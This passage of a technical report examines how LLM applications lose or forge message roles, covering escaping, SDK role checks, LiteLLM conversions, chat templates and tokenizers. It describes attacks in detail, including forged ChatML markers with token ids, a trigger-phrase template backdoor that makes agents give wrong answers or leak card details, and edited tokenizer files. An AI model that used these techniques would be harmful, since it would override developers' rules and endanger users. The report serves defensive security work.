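| Llama 2 | 2 of 6 | 88% → 52% | 33% → 0% | 100% → 94% |
| ChatML | 0 of 2 | 96% → 94% | 15% → 10% | 88% → 90% |
| Llama 3 | 0 of 3 | 100% → 100% | 56% → 12% | 100% → 94% |
| XML-style tags | 0 of 4 | 100% → 100% | 94% → 75% | 100% → 94% |

GPT-4o mini is the informative case because it followed enough of the attacks for escaping to make a difference. Escaping reduced the share of attacks with Llama 3 markers that it followed from 56% to 12%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini obeyed a bare instruction almost every time, so breaking up the markers could hardly help them. Escaping doesn't alter attacks that use Markdown headings or the Human and Assistant labels, so the lack of change in those results shows little.

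With all marker styles combined, escaping reduced successful hijacks from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini and from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Secret extraction fell most on GPT-4.1 mini, from 35% to 29%, but none of the reductions in extraction was statistically significant. Even the significant results are weaker than they appear, because the three runs repeated identical prompts, so each cell of the table rests on only 16 distinct scenarios. Rashidi acknowledges this and doesn't claim significance for individual marker styles.

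Attacks with forged markers often succeeded less than attacks without markers. GPT-4o mini followed 88% of the bare instructions but only 15% of the attacks with raw ChatML markers. Rashidi interprets this as the model not treating such markers as authoritative inside a message. That may be right, but the results aren't strictly comparable, because each marker style came with its own template around the inserted text, so the developer's part of the prompt changed too.

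The study probably overstates how much escaping would help against a determined attacker, because its attack always used the same markers as the template. A real attacker can mix markers, and would naturally try a colon or a Markdown heading against an escaped slot in a ChatML-style template. Rashidi recommends neutralising the untrusted text "against the delimiter scheme actually in use", which still lets attackers use markers from other schemes.

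The choice of model mattered far more than the number of braces. Rashidi also points out that newer models weren't reliably safer, as GPT-4.1 mini did worse than the older GPT-4o mini. But all three OpenAI models were old by 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models most applications now use.

#### Why the result doesn't carry over to message tags

Rashidi chose to send one flattened message because, according to the paper, this is how Semantic Kernel handles Handlebars templates. For templates with `<message>` tags, Microsoft's own documentation contradicts this. (The paper also calls Handlebars the default format, but Microsoft's *Enhanced templating in Semantic Kernel for Python* (2024) gives that label to Semantic Kernel's own format.)

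The difference matters when a customer's message contains a ChatML marker. In Rashidi's set-up, the model reads the marker with `&lt;` in place of the angle bracket. With Semantic Kernel's message tags, the parser decodes `&lt;` back to an angle bracket, so the application sends the marker intact. The encoding still keeps the marker inside the user message, but it no longer provides the protection against ChatML and Llama 3 markers that Rashidi measured. Protection then depends on the provider or serving engine treating the marker as plain text.

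The models in Rashidi's trials ran behind APIs and received the markers as ordinary text, so the study measured how they react to text that looks like a boundary. It didn't test a serving engine that converts surviving markers into reserved tokens, where Rashidi expects the raw slot to be more dangerous.

### Roles supplied by the browser

When the server accepts a list of messages from the browser, a user can write "system" in the role field, without the special syntax that all the attacks described so far need.

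This arrangement is common because a chat page already has the conversation in memory, so it can send the whole list with each new question and the server doesn't need to store anything. *AI SDK 5 Beta*, the web company Vercel's announcement of a JavaScript library for calling models, includes such a server function, which reads `messages` from the request, converts them to the library's format for models, and passes them on. The page would normally send only user and assistant messages, but anyone can edit a request before it leaves their computer.

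Vercel warned of the risk in a source code comment, which tells developers to strongly prefer the separate system parameter, partly because it gives more resilience against prompt injection. But few developers read the comments in a library's type definitions. Until version 6.0.169, the AI SDK accepted system messages in the message list without warning, according to the security company Aikido (2026), which classed this as a medium-risk vulnerability. An attacker could use this vulnerability to override the developer's instructions in any application that forwarded the list.

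Version 6.0.170 added an option, `allowSystemInMessages`. By default, the library still accepted a system message and issued a warning. Vercel's documentation for version 5 describes the same behaviour, so the company seems to have brought the change to its older release line too. A warning helps a developer who reads the logs but doesn't stop the request. Setting the option to false makes the library throw an error instead.

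Version 7 of Vercel's AI SDK rejects system messages in the message list by default. *Migrate AI SDK 6.x to 7.0* tells developers to put their instructions in the separate `instructions` option (formerly `system`) and to allow system messages in the list only if users can't submit or edit them.

The default is less clear for late releases of version 6. According to Vercel's release note for *ai@6.0.188*, that release added the option to `ToolLoopAgent`, the library's class for agents that call tools repeatedly, and leaving it unset means rejection. Either the default in version 6 was stricter for agents than for the other functions, or the note describes version 7's behaviour. Developers who still use version 6 can avoid relying on the default by setting the option to false.

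Upgrading can break an application whose stored conversations contain system messages. Vercel's automatic migration scripts rename `system` to `instructions`, but none of the scripts Vercel lists removes system messages from stored conversations. The quickest fix is to set `allowSystemInMessages` to true, but this reopens the vulnerability if the conversations pass through the browser. It is safer to remove the system messages from the stored conversations and supply the instructions on the server.

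Not every library has such a check, and some applications have none because they call a provider directly. TanStack, which makes a competing library, tells developers moving from Vercel's SDK that the chat function in its own library takes the client's messages "as they are". Those developers should test whether the function lets through a system message from the browser before they rely on it.

Some applications send the browser's message list straight to Anthropic. Earlier Claude models did not accept system messages in that list, which accidentally prevented users from adding their own. Newer Claude models accept them if they follow Anthropic's placement rules, which a user who controls the entire list can easily meet. A developer could therefore remove the safeguard just by changing the model's name.

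Even Vercel's strict default checks only for the system role, so a user can still forge assistant messages. The application can prevent all such forgery by keeping the conversation on the server, accepting only the text of the new question, and labeling that text "user" itself.

### Untrusted text in the instructions

Role checks don't help when a developer deliberately puts a user's text in the instructions. In Merit Systems' *Passing System Prompts from Client to Server*, a tutorial for Vercel's SDK, the browser sends a string along with the chat, and the server uses it as the system prompt. The example string is an instruction to be "as sycophantic as possible". The library accepts the text because it arrives through the parameter that Vercel recommends for instructions. This is harmless if the application has no rules or secrets to protect, but otherwise a user can replace the rules by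 editing the request.

More often, the developer inserts a single value, such as a persona or a name, into a longer system message. GitHub documents a check for this pattern in CodeQL, its tool for finding security flaws in source code. In the version it marks as good, users can choose a persona for the assistant, but the server accepts only "pirate", "teacher" or "poet" and rejects anything else with a 400 error, so the system message contains only text that the developer approved. GitHub warns that the same problem can occur outside system prompts, and gives an example in which a user's value becomes part of a tool description that the application sends to the model as its own.

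A developer can't limit free text, such as a customer's first name, to a fixed list. OpenAI compares the developer message to a function definition and the user message to its arguments, which suggests that the name belongs in a user message. In the outdoor shop's template, the developer could move the name there and keep the instruction to address customers by name in the system message. If a customer then registered with an instruction instead of a name, that instruction would have only a user's authority.

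## How libraries convert roles for models that lack them

An application can give every text the right role and then call a model that doesn't accept all of those roles. Some models have no system role, some require user and assistant messages to alternate, and some interfaces take only a single string. Integration libraries handle these differences with adapters, code that converts a common message format into the one a given provider or model accepts. LiteLLM exists mainly to translate messages from OpenAI's format for many other providers.

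### Why libraries convert at all

Without conversion, the request often fails. OpenAI's o1-mini rejected any request with a system message, according to *OpenAI o1 models support 'developer' role instead of 'system' role* (dolukhanov), a bug report for the Java library Spring AI. *Conversation Role Alternation Error with Gemma-3-12b-it Model* (henrywang0314) describes a similar problem in June 2025 with Gemma 3 on vLLM. When the application handed a conversation from one agent to another, the roles stopped alternating and the request returned an error.

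Conversion also makes applications portable. A developer can try another provider's model by changing the model name, without rewriting the code that builds the messages. Conversion matters more for a gateway that splits traffic between OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock, because without it the same request would succeed or fail depending on which provider receives it.

There are good reasons to convert roles, but some conversions discard the role of a text, and the caller usually gets the same kind of reply as when the role is preserved.

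### Moving and renaming system text

The safest conversion moves system text into a separate parameter. LiteLLM does this when it sends an OpenAI-style message list to Claude, as the University of San Francisco's *System Prompts in LLMs and Their Treatment* (2025) explains. Newer Claude models that accept system messages in the list still need this conversion, because AWS specifies that a system message can't be the first entry.

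In principle this keeps both the text of the instructions and their authority, but LiteLLM once dropped some of the text. LiteLLM's *fix(bedrock): wrong system prompt transformation* (2025) describes a system message made of several text blocks, of which only the last, "He likes baking.", reached Bedrock. The shortened request was still well formed, so the only symptom would have been a poor answer to the user's question, "What is my name?" LiteLLM merged the fix in April 2025.

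Renaming "developer" to "system" is usually harmless too, except in harmony, where the two are separate levels. LiteLLM makes this change for providers other than OpenAI, most of which have no developer role.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's own API renames these roles. In a forum thread, *How is Developer Message Better than System Prompt*, a reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff said that the API converted system messages to developer messages for o1, and developer messages to system messages for GPT-4o. Another participant called the second claim a lie and quoted a 400 error in which the API rejected the developer role. The conversion may have worked for some model versions and not others. These models are all old now, but developers still have to test the exact model they call.

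An earlier version of LiteLLM changed the role "system" to "user" for o1 models. This allowed the request to go through, but it gave the developer's rules only a user's authority.

### Merging system text into another message

LiteLLM's general method for models without a system role is to merge system text into other messages. A developer switches this on by setting `supports_system_message` to false. LiteLLM's *Input Params*, in a late 2026 edition covering version 1.109.0, says only that LiteLLM "then remaps those messages", but a comment in an older copy of the source code gives the rules. If the next message comes from the user or the assistant, LiteLLM merges the system text into it. If the next message is another system message, LiteLLM sends the first one as a separate user message.

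Suppose a shop's system message is "Never offer more than 10% off." and a customer writes "I'd like 30% off this tent." With the two texts joined by a space, the model's input is a single message:

`{"role": "user", "content": "Never offer more than 10% off. I'd like 30% off this tent."}`

The conversion keeps the words but drops the first sentence's system role, so a model trained to put system messages above user messages cannot apply that priority here. It also removes the boundary between the two texts, so the model has to guess from the wording that the shop wrote the first sentence and the customer wrote the second. The request would be identical if the application had no system message and the customer typed both sentences. A customer could also start their message with a correction, which would then read as though the shop had changed its own rule.

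The developer can restore some of this by writing a label such as "Shop policy:" before the rule, but the customer can type the same label.

Merging into an assistant message has a stranger result. The model then reads the developer's rule as part of something it said itself.

Some models accept a system message only at the start of a conversation, so later ones need separate handling. Syraxius (2026), a contributor to vLLM, tried leaving such a message in place, sending it as a user message with tags around it, and merging it into the system message at the top. He chose the last. Merging preserves the instruction's authority but not its timing, so a rule meant to apply from the tenth message on now seems to have applied from the beginning. It also changes the start of the prompt, which interferes with caching. Syraxius accepted this because the text rarely changes.

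A conversion can also drop the system text entirely. In *Update the tempalte so that the system prompt will not be ignored*, gary1999 reported on Hugging Face that a model's chat template left out the system prompt whenever the conversation ended with a tool result instead of a user message. If so, the model read outside material, where indirect injections arrive, without the developer's rules.

### Joining messages and inserting turns

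When two user messages come in a row and the model requires alternation, an adapter can join them or insert an assistant message between them. Anthropic's API joins them itself. LiteLLM's `ensure_alternating_roles` option inserts a message, and the caller can choose its text. In an older version of LiteLLM, the default assistant text was "Please continue." The matching option for user messages was meant for clients such as Autogen, a library for conversations between agents. According to LiteLLM, such clients don't always start and end with a user message.

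Inserting a turn keeps the two original messages apart, but the model then receives a statement that nobody made, which can have side effects. *Fix unintended user message text that triggers content filters* (KrshnKush, 2026), a proposed change to a Google project, described a fallback user message that the software added after tool calls when it used LiteLLM with OpenAI or Azure models. The message told the model to handle requests "as specified in the System Instruction", and it set off content filters, perhaps because a user message that appeals to the system instructions resembles an attack.

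Agno's *LiteLLM Append Trailing User Message* describes how Agno, a library for building agents, can add a user message containing the word "continue" when a conversation ends with an assistant message. Agno does this automatically for Claude 4.6 and later, which no longer support prefilling, where the developer writes the start of a reply and the model continues it. The added message prevents the request from being rejected. But a developer who used prefilling to force a certain format now gets a new turn instead of a continuation, and no error reveals the problem.

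#### LiteLLM's repairs to tool conversations

LiteLLM makes further changes when a developer sets `modify_params` to true. LiteLLM's *Message Sanitization for Tool Calling for anthropic models* lists three, which in late 2026 applied only to Anthropic's models:

- If the model called a tool and no result follows, LiteLLM adds a made-up result.
- If a tool result refers to a call that isn't in the conversation, LiteLLM deletes the result.
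- If a user or assistant message is empty, LiteLLM fills it with a bracketed placeholder that begins with "System:".

According to the made-up result, the user skipped or interrupted the tool. This can be false, because LiteLLM's own list of causes includes network problems. The model might then tell a customer that they cancelled an order lookup when the connection had failed. The placeholders also name the system role in plain text inside user, assistant and tool messages, and any user can type the same bracketed text.

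LiteLLM recommends the setting for production. The setting is global, so a developer can't enable it for only one call. Developers also can't switch on the three repairs separately.

### Which conversions warn the caller

LiteLLM is much stricter about parameters than about messages. By default, it raises an exception if the caller passes an OpenAI parameter that the model doesn't support, and it discards the parameter only if the developer sets `drop_params`. The table shows how its message conversions compare, according to its late 2026 documentation.

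| Input | What LiteLLM does | How the developer enables it | What the caller sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported OpenAI parameter | Refuses the call | Default | An exception |
| System message for a model without that role | Moves the text to another role | `supports_system_message=False` | No warning documented |
| Roles that don't alternate | Inserts user or assistant messages | `ensure_alternating_roles=True` | No warning documented |
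| Missing or unmatched tool results, empty messages | Adds, deletes or fills messages | `modify_params=True` | Debug log messages only |

These message conversions are opt-in, but a team may have enabled them months ago in a configuration file written for a different model. The tool repairs also leave the caller's list of messages unchanged, so an application that logs this list will record a different conversation from the one the model received. To see what the model received, the developer has to log the request that LiteLLM sends.

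### Flattened transcripts

Flattening turns the whole conversation into one string, as a chat template does, but generic helpers usually mark turns with ordinary words instead of reserved tokens.

LiteLLM flattens messages for providers that take a single text prompt. LiteLLM's *Prompt Formatting* lists Ollama, Replicate and SageMaker among these providers. LiteLLM sends messages unchanged to Hugging Face and Together AI. For Ollama, it flattens them if the model name starts with `ollama/` but not if it starts with `ollama_chat/`. To build the prompt, LiteLLM tries to use the model's own template. An older copy of its source also contains a generic function that joins the contents of all messages with spaces and omits the roles, so the prompt has no role boundaries and an attacker does not need to forge one.

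By default, LangChain's helper `get_buffer_string` writes each message on a new line after a label such as "Human:", "AI:" or "System:". This has the same weakness as Anthropic's old transcript format, since a user can type a line break, "AI:" and a sentence that the model never said. The generic prompt conversion in LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to documents, also writes labelled lines and has the same ambiguity.

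LangChain added an alternative in version 1.2.8 of its core package, released in February 2026. With `format="xml"`, the function puts each message in a tag with the role as an attribute, and escapes the content much as Semantic Kernel does. The function's reference page, *get_buffer_string*, recommends this format for content that may contain role-like prefixes. As of November 2026, the labelled lines were still the default.

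The labelled lines omit images, audio and other non-text content. The XML form can refer to images by address, but it omits images embedded in the message and cuts plain-text documents to 500 characters.

An ambiguous transcript matters little in a log file, but it matters more when another model reads it. CodSpeed's *fix(langchain): use `get_buffer_string` for message summarization*, a performance report from about January 2026, records a merged LangChain change that uses the helper when a model summarises conversations. The XML form hadn't been released at that point. If a customer's message contained a forged "System:" line, the summarising model could report it as one of the developer's rules. Later requests would then repeat the false attribution, because they include the summary in place of the original message. Escaping makes the true message boundaries recoverable, but the summarising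 model still has to respect them.

### How much models heed the role

Losing a role in conversion does little harm unless models pay attention to roles. The effect of a role is hard to measure because system and user messages usually also differ in position and wording. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied role, position and wording separately in *Position, Role or Label?*.

The study used 1,080 short tasks, each with up to five incompatible instructions, such as different capitalisation styles for the fields in a data file. The instructions came from an operator's policy, a repository's configuration, a user, a tool result and a saved note. The researchers kept the wording fixed while they changed the order, moved the policy between the system message and a labelled user message, or combined two instructions in one message. For gpt-oss, they used the developer message in place of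 the system message. They collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models and scored them with code.

The table gives ranges across the models in each family. The percentages count only replies that followed one of the instructions.

| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two instructions wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two instructions wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
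| System text sent first beats a later instruction | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Change when labelled user text becomes real system text, in tool and file tasks | −6 to −49 points | −9 to −30 points | −11 to −14 points |

The top two rows compare a user's instruction with a saved note, both of which arrive under the user role. Qwen 3 mostly follows the later one if they are in separate messages and the earlier one if they share a message. An adapter that joins two user messages can therefore change which instruction the model obeys, even if it leaves their wording intact.

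For the Qwen models, merging system text into a user message may do less harm than expected, because the system role added so little to the effect of a policy sent first. In tool and file tasks, every model followed the policy better as labelled user text. But Laddha and colleagues note that the chat formats write tool definitions into the system or developer message, so moving the policy also separated it from those definitions. In the formatting tasks, which had no task tools, the advantage of user text didn't appear in any model. The labelled policy also had its own user message, whereas LiteLLM's merge combines system text with the user's words, so the result doesn't show that such a merge is safe.

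Turning developer messages into user messages does more harm with the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank roles. When the policy came last, the models followed it in about 88% of conflicts if it was a developer message, against 54% to 63% if it was labelled user text. Even when the policy came first, the real developer role helped by 11 to 14 points in formatting tasks and 19 to 26 points in ordering and refusal tasks.

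Moving a late system message to the top, as Syraxius's solution does, can also make it less effective. Sending the policy last instead of first raised its success by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points on gpt-oss. An adapter for Qwen 3.5 has few alternatives, because the chat template rejects a system message anywhere but at the start.

These figures come from tests of self-hosted models, using short English instructions, mostly one line each, that weren't designed to trick them. Models hosted by a provider may behave differently. The gpt-oss figures are also weaker when they include replies in which the model took no action. With those replies included, the 20-billion-parameter model followed a developer message sent first in 35% of its conflicts, instead of 63%.

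Labels in ordinary text can have a large effect too. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) measured how often models adopted a supplied assertion, such as "The answer is (X)", under different labels. GPT-5.5 adopted it 96% of the time after "Instruction:" and 12% of the time after "Example:". For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 75% and 5%. This supports labelling a developer's text after a merge, but it also shows why labelled lines are risky, since users can type "Instruction:" too. Putting the text inside an outer label seems to help. GPT-5.5 adopted the assertion only 6% of the time when the "Instruction:" label was inside an "Example:" label, though the experiment didn't include attackers who try to break out of the outer label.

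*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* reports that style also outweighs role tags in the models' internal states. The researchers placed the same content inside each role's tags, trained classifiers to read the role from those states, and found the same result in all four architectures they tested. A merged system rule may therefore keep some of its influence if it still sounds like a policy, and a customer's message that imitates a policy may gain some influence too.

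When a model receives two conflicting instructions, users seldom learn of the conflict. In the study by Laddha and colleagues, at most 3% of replies mentioned it or hedged. If an adapter's merge causes the shop's assistant to grant the 30% discount, the reply will probably just confirm the price.

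## Which chat template is used, and who can change it

After an adapter produces a message list that the model accepts, the chat template turns the list into text. A template can omit messages, change their roles or add new ones, so whoever chooses it can undo the adapter's work. An attacker at this step needs control of a model file, a tokenizer file or a request option, but doesn't need to get any text into a message.

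### Where the engine looks for a template

Models for Transformers usually keep the template in the tokenizer's configuration, under the name `chat_template`. Transformers 4.53.3 also looks for a folder of additional templates. *Error 404 when downloading the tokenizer* describes a user who got an error because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had no such folder. GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file, stores the template as text next to the weights.

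The engine's operator can replace the model's template using a command-line option, such as `--chat-template` in vLLM or `--chat-template-file` in llama.cpp. Some engines also accept a template in the request.

In an April 2026 copy of *chat.cpp*, llama.cpp uses the operator's template if one is supplied and doesn't read the ones in the model file. Otherwise, it reads the file's default template and, if there is one, a separate template for conversations with tools. If the file has only the tool template, llama.cpp also uses it as the default. If the file has neither, llama.cpp falls back to ChatML.

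The function that selects the template logs nothing when it uses the fallback template, but it sets a flag that other parts of the program can check. The fallback template copies the role word from the message without checking it against a list of known roles.

llama.cpp has become stricter about broken templates. According to an older commit message shown with llama.cpp's *Server tests*, it also fell back to ChatML when it couldn't parse a template. The April 2026 code raises an error instead, unless only the tool template is broken, in which case it logs the problem and ignores that template.

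llama.cpp edits some templates before using them. In templates for OpenAI's harmony format, it disables a check for channel markers inside message content, because the check made the template throw an error. It makes a similar edit to some templates that use Mistral's tool-call marker. Both edits are labeled temporary in code comments. An operator who compares the model's template with the official one will find no difference, although llama.cpp runs an altered version.

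### How Transformers stopped guessing

Transformers also used to fall back on a default template, which depended on the tokenizer's class, the code that handles one type of tokenizer. In an early version of Hugging Face's code, the general class used ChatML and logged a warning. The class for BlenderBot, an older chatbot, only put whitespace between messages, so the rendered text had no role labels.

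These defaults often didn't fit, because a fine-tuned model can keep its base model's tokenizer class even if its makers trained it on another chat format. Hugging Face's *Refactor default chat template warnings* includes a warning that the fallback is "very error-prone" for this reason and will be removed in version 4.43. In *No chat_template is present in tokenizer_config.json*, antonpolishko quotes an error from vLLM's logs stating that defaults are no longer allowed as of version 4.44.

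Without a template, Transformers now raises a `ValueError`, and vLLM returns an error to the caller. In August 2024 lonngxiang (2024), in *[Usage]: run gguf model need template,how to write?*, reported that vLLM had rejected a request to a GGUF model with a 400 error because a template was missing. Under the rules in llama.cpp's April 2026 code, a file without a template would have produced an ordinary reply. The error is inconvenient, but it makes the operator choose a format before the application relies on one.

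### What a mismatched template does

When llama.cpp falls back to ChatML for a model whose vocabulary has no ChatML markers, the tokenizer splits each marker into ordinary tokens. Users can then type exact copies of the boundaries, as they can in Llama 2's format, even if the model's own format has reserved tokens. The model also wasn't taught during chat training to treat these markers as boundaries. It may still reply sensibly, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

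A mismatch can also weaken a model's refusals. *ChatBug*, a study cited in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), found that models given a format they were not trained on complied with requests they would otherwise have refused.

Developers can apply even the right template incorrectly. Hugging Face advises developers who render a chat as text and encode it separately to turn off the tokenizer's automatic special tokens, because the template has already added them and duplicates make the model perform worse.

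Sometimes it isn't clear which template is right. In *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a user of vLLM 0.20.0 found that the template in vLLM's guide left out the model's reasoning during tool calls. The user fixed this by removing the option that selected that template, so that vLLM went back to the model's own. The reply still recommended the guide's template, because the model's own might not suit vLLM's parsers.

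People who fine-tune a model can change its chat format properly because they can also change the model, whereas a command-line option changes only the text the model receives. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a function that copies a template from one tokenizer to another, adds the tokens the new format needs, and enlarges the model's vocabulary to match. The model still has to learn those tokens in training.

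### Templates as programs

A chat template can contain conditions, loops and reusable functions, and the engine runs it on every request. If the engine runs it with ordinary Jinja, a malicious template may be able to reach Python's internals and execute commands on the server.

Transformers 4 runs chat templates in Jinja's `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, which blocks access to unsafe parts of Python and stops a template from modifying the lists and dictionaries it receives, such as the caller's messages. A template can still write any text into the prompt.

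Other projects have left the sandbox out. In May 2024 a researcher disclosed that llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, ran templates from model files without a sandbox, and the project fixed this in version 0.2.72. Almost two years later, the same mistake turned up in SGLang, another serving engine. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), a malicious template in a model file could execute code through SGLang's reranking endpoint, which sorts search results by relevance. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

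### Templates supplied in a request

vLLM used to accept a template from anyone who could set the relevant fields in a request. An advisory that GitLab's *CVE-2025-61620* (2025) dates to 7 October 2025 warned that an attacker could send a template with loops that used up the server's processor time or memory. A sandbox doesn't solve this, because loops are a normal part of Jinja.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026) describes how callers could get around a block on the `chat_template` field by sending `chat_template_kwargs`, a set of extra arguments for the template. vLLM copied these over its own settings, so an argument named `chat_template` replaced the server's template. The flaw affected versions from 0.5.1 until the fix in 0.11.0.

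*CVE-2025-61620*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, traces the setting `--trust-request-chat-template` to that fix. The setting is off by default, and was still off in vLLM documentation from May 2026. The sources differ on what happens when a caller sends a template while it is off. According to documentation from Red Hat, which distributes vLLM to businesses, the server always uses the operator's template or the tokenizer's. Miggo concludes from the code that the server rejects the request. The caller's template doesn't run in either case, but the caller finds out only if the request is rejected.

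The advisory covers only denial of service, but the old behaviour also put role separation at risk. If an application added a system message to each request from a browser and forwarded every other field unchanged, a user could have included a template that skips system messages, and the model would never have received the developer's rules. The application's log would still have shown a correct list of messages.

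Callers can still pass arguments to the server's own template, for instance to turn a model's reasoning on or off. These arguments led to a second advisory in November 2025, because vLLM used some of them before checking them against the template. Any authenticated user could block the server this way, according to GCVE's *GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p* (2025). Red Hat (2025) lists versions from 0.5.5 up to but not including 0.11.1 as affected.

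### Backdoors in templates

Fogel and colleagues tested what a malicious template can do without escaping the sandbox. Their attacker downloads a GGUF model, changes its template and publishes the result on a site such as Hugging Face. The attacker can't change the weights or the training data and has no access to the victim's servers.

This is a realistic position for an attacker, because model developers often publish only full-size weights. Other people convert these into the smaller GGUF files that many users run, so downloading models from third parties is already normal.

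The change takes fewer than ten lines. If the latest user message contains a chosen phrase, the template adds an instruction in the system role, ahead of the developer's system prompt. Without the phrase, the altered template produces the same text as the original. The attacker picks a phrase that users are likely to type anyway, such as "please answer precisely".

The researchers tried this on 18 models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss. One hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions, and another was to include the attacker's link. They then tested three of the models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether attackers can hijack agents.

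| Measure | Altered template, no trigger phrase | Altered template, trigger phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy, average of 18 models | about 90% | 15% |
| Attacker's link included, visible | 0% | 90% |
| Attacker's link included, in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Attacker's link included, encoded | 0% | 67% |
| Agent hijacked, Mistral-8B | under 1% | 61% |
| Agent hijacked, gpt-oss-20b | under 1% | 69% |
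| Agent hijacked, Qwen3-8B | under 1% | 19% |

With the trigger phrase, accuracy varied a lot between models. Llama-3.1-70B gave almost no correct answers, while Qwen3-4B still got 68% right. Only three models ran on all four engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and their accuracy fell to between 2% and 10% on every engine.

These large effects aren't very surprising, because the models received a correctly marked system instruction and followed it. The study is more informative about how the instruction reaches the model. Prompt-injection defences usually check user messages and retrieved text, and the template adds its instruction after those checks. On AgentDojo, a defence that puts delimiters around untrusted data made no measurable difference.

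Fogel and colleagues say the backdoor bypassed every defence they tested, which is a slight overstatement. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced the attack success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks, which makes it impractical.

In a more realistic demonstration, a shopping agent reached a checkout page that contained the trigger words. In all four trials, it sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In their notes for reproducing these trials, the researchers load the altered template through a llama.cpp command-line option, so the trials don't test its delivery inside a model file.

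#### What the hub scans missed

The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and the platform's automatic scans did not flag them. The scans check for known malware and unsafe ways of loading files, but the altered template was plain text that used ordinary Jinja. The researchers removed the models afterwards.

The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. The company replied that the problem wasn't a vulnerability in its system, but that it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio, which makes an application for running models on personal computers, answered that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. When the study came out, neither company had committed to a fix.

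#### Checking where a template came from

A template is readable text, so it is much easier to inspect than a model's weights. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes (short fingerprints of the text) and lists any changed lines. A company could run it before each deployment, but it would need a trusted original for comparison, and the tool flags harmless changes too, such as a system prompt the company added itself.

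They also propose that platforms scan for templates that search a user's message for a specific phrase and then add system text. Such a scanner would have detected the study's examples, but an attacker could evade it by encoding the phrase. The researchers argue that the longer-term answer is verified provenance, a record of who wrote a template and whether anyone has changed it since. GGUF files normally have no signatures to verify this.

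A platform could plausibly review every distinct chat template once and then examine only new ones. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, but the researchers counted only 3,130 distinct templates.

Operators can also supply a reviewed copy of the original developer's template, which doesn't depend on the platform. llama.cpp then ignores the templates in the model file, so a backdoor bundled in them doesn't run. The operator has to keep the copy up to date.

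The template's position can also help defenders. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that remove role markers from user messages and label the remaining text as untrusted. Together with a safety-oriented system prompt, these templates raised the refusal rate for jailbreak attempts by an average of about 12 percentage points across seven models. But they remove markers silently, so if a user asks what a ChatML marker means, the marker may be missing from the question the model receives.

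### Edited tokenizer files

Even a correct template doesn't guarantee that the model receives the right token ids. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* demonstrates this with the tokenizer of BERT, an older language model. In the prompt "deny all unauthorized users", the tokenizer normally encodes "deny" as 9772. NVIDIA's security team edited one entry in the tokenizer's file so that the model receives 3499, the id for "allow", while anyone reading the prompt still sees "deny".

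The same kind of edit can affect replies. If the model correctly produces the id for "deny", an altered tokenizer can turn it into "allow" before it reaches the user or another program.

The attacker needs write access to the tokenizer file, either in the online repository or in the copy on the victim's computer. They could also change the file while someone builds a software container, or point the application to a different folder of stored files. The template attack requires less access because the victim voluntarily downloads the altered file.

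NVIDIA's example changes an ordinary word, but NVIDIA notes that an attacker with this access can map any string to any id. In a chat model, those ids could include the ones reserved for role markers. A harmless-looking word in a user's message could then start a new system message, even though the template and the rendered text were correct.

NVIDIA recommends pinning tokenizer file versions and checking the files at runtime, since an attacker may change a file after an earlier check. It also recommends logging token ids, because a text-only log may look normal.

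## Whether message text can become a boundary token

An attacker can often create a false boundary by typing a marker into a message, without access to the model's template or tokenizer files. Many tokenizers convert marker text into the reserved token wherever it appears, including in a customer's question or a web page that a tool fetched.

### How a typed marker becomes a real one

Suppose a user of Qwen2.5 sends the question from the arithmetic example, followed by the model's closing marker, a line break, the opening marker, the word "system", another line break and an instruction. In the request, all of this is still one user message, because JSON ends a string with a quotation mark and chat markers have no effect there.

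When a user's message contains an opening marker followed by "system", the chat template copies the message into its output and writes its own markers around it, including an opening marker before "user". The two opening markers are identical, and a plain string doesn't record who wrote each one.

A Hugging Face tokenizer processes this string in two steps. It first searches for entries from a table of added tokens, which are strings with an id of their own. Where it finds one, it writes that id and cuts the string. The text between the cuts then goes to the subword model, which breaks ordinary text into tokens. With Qwen2.5's ids, the result begins like this:

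`151644, 872, 198, 3838, 594, 220, 17, 10, 17, 30, 151645, 198, 151644, 8948, 198`

The first three ids open the user message, and the next seven are the question. The last five close the message and open a system message that the application never sent.

Filling in the chat template first and then tokenizing the resulting text is usually called render-then-tokenize. It is popular because the template can be an ordinary text program that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

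As with the Phi-3 marker, the same characters can also reach the model as ordinary tokens. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that encoding the characters this way lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of the four model families tested.

This protection has to apply in the last tokenizer call before the ids reach the model. If a developer encodes a message safely and then turns the ids back into text, the next tokenizer would convert the marker into a boundary token.

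### What common libraries do by default

Transformers renders the whole conversation and converts every marker it finds to a reserved id, including markers in message text. vLLM's chat endpoint has the same problem. Zhan and colleagues placed six chat and tool markers in user messages and in tool results on vLLM 0.11.0, and all six reached the model as reserved ids in both places.

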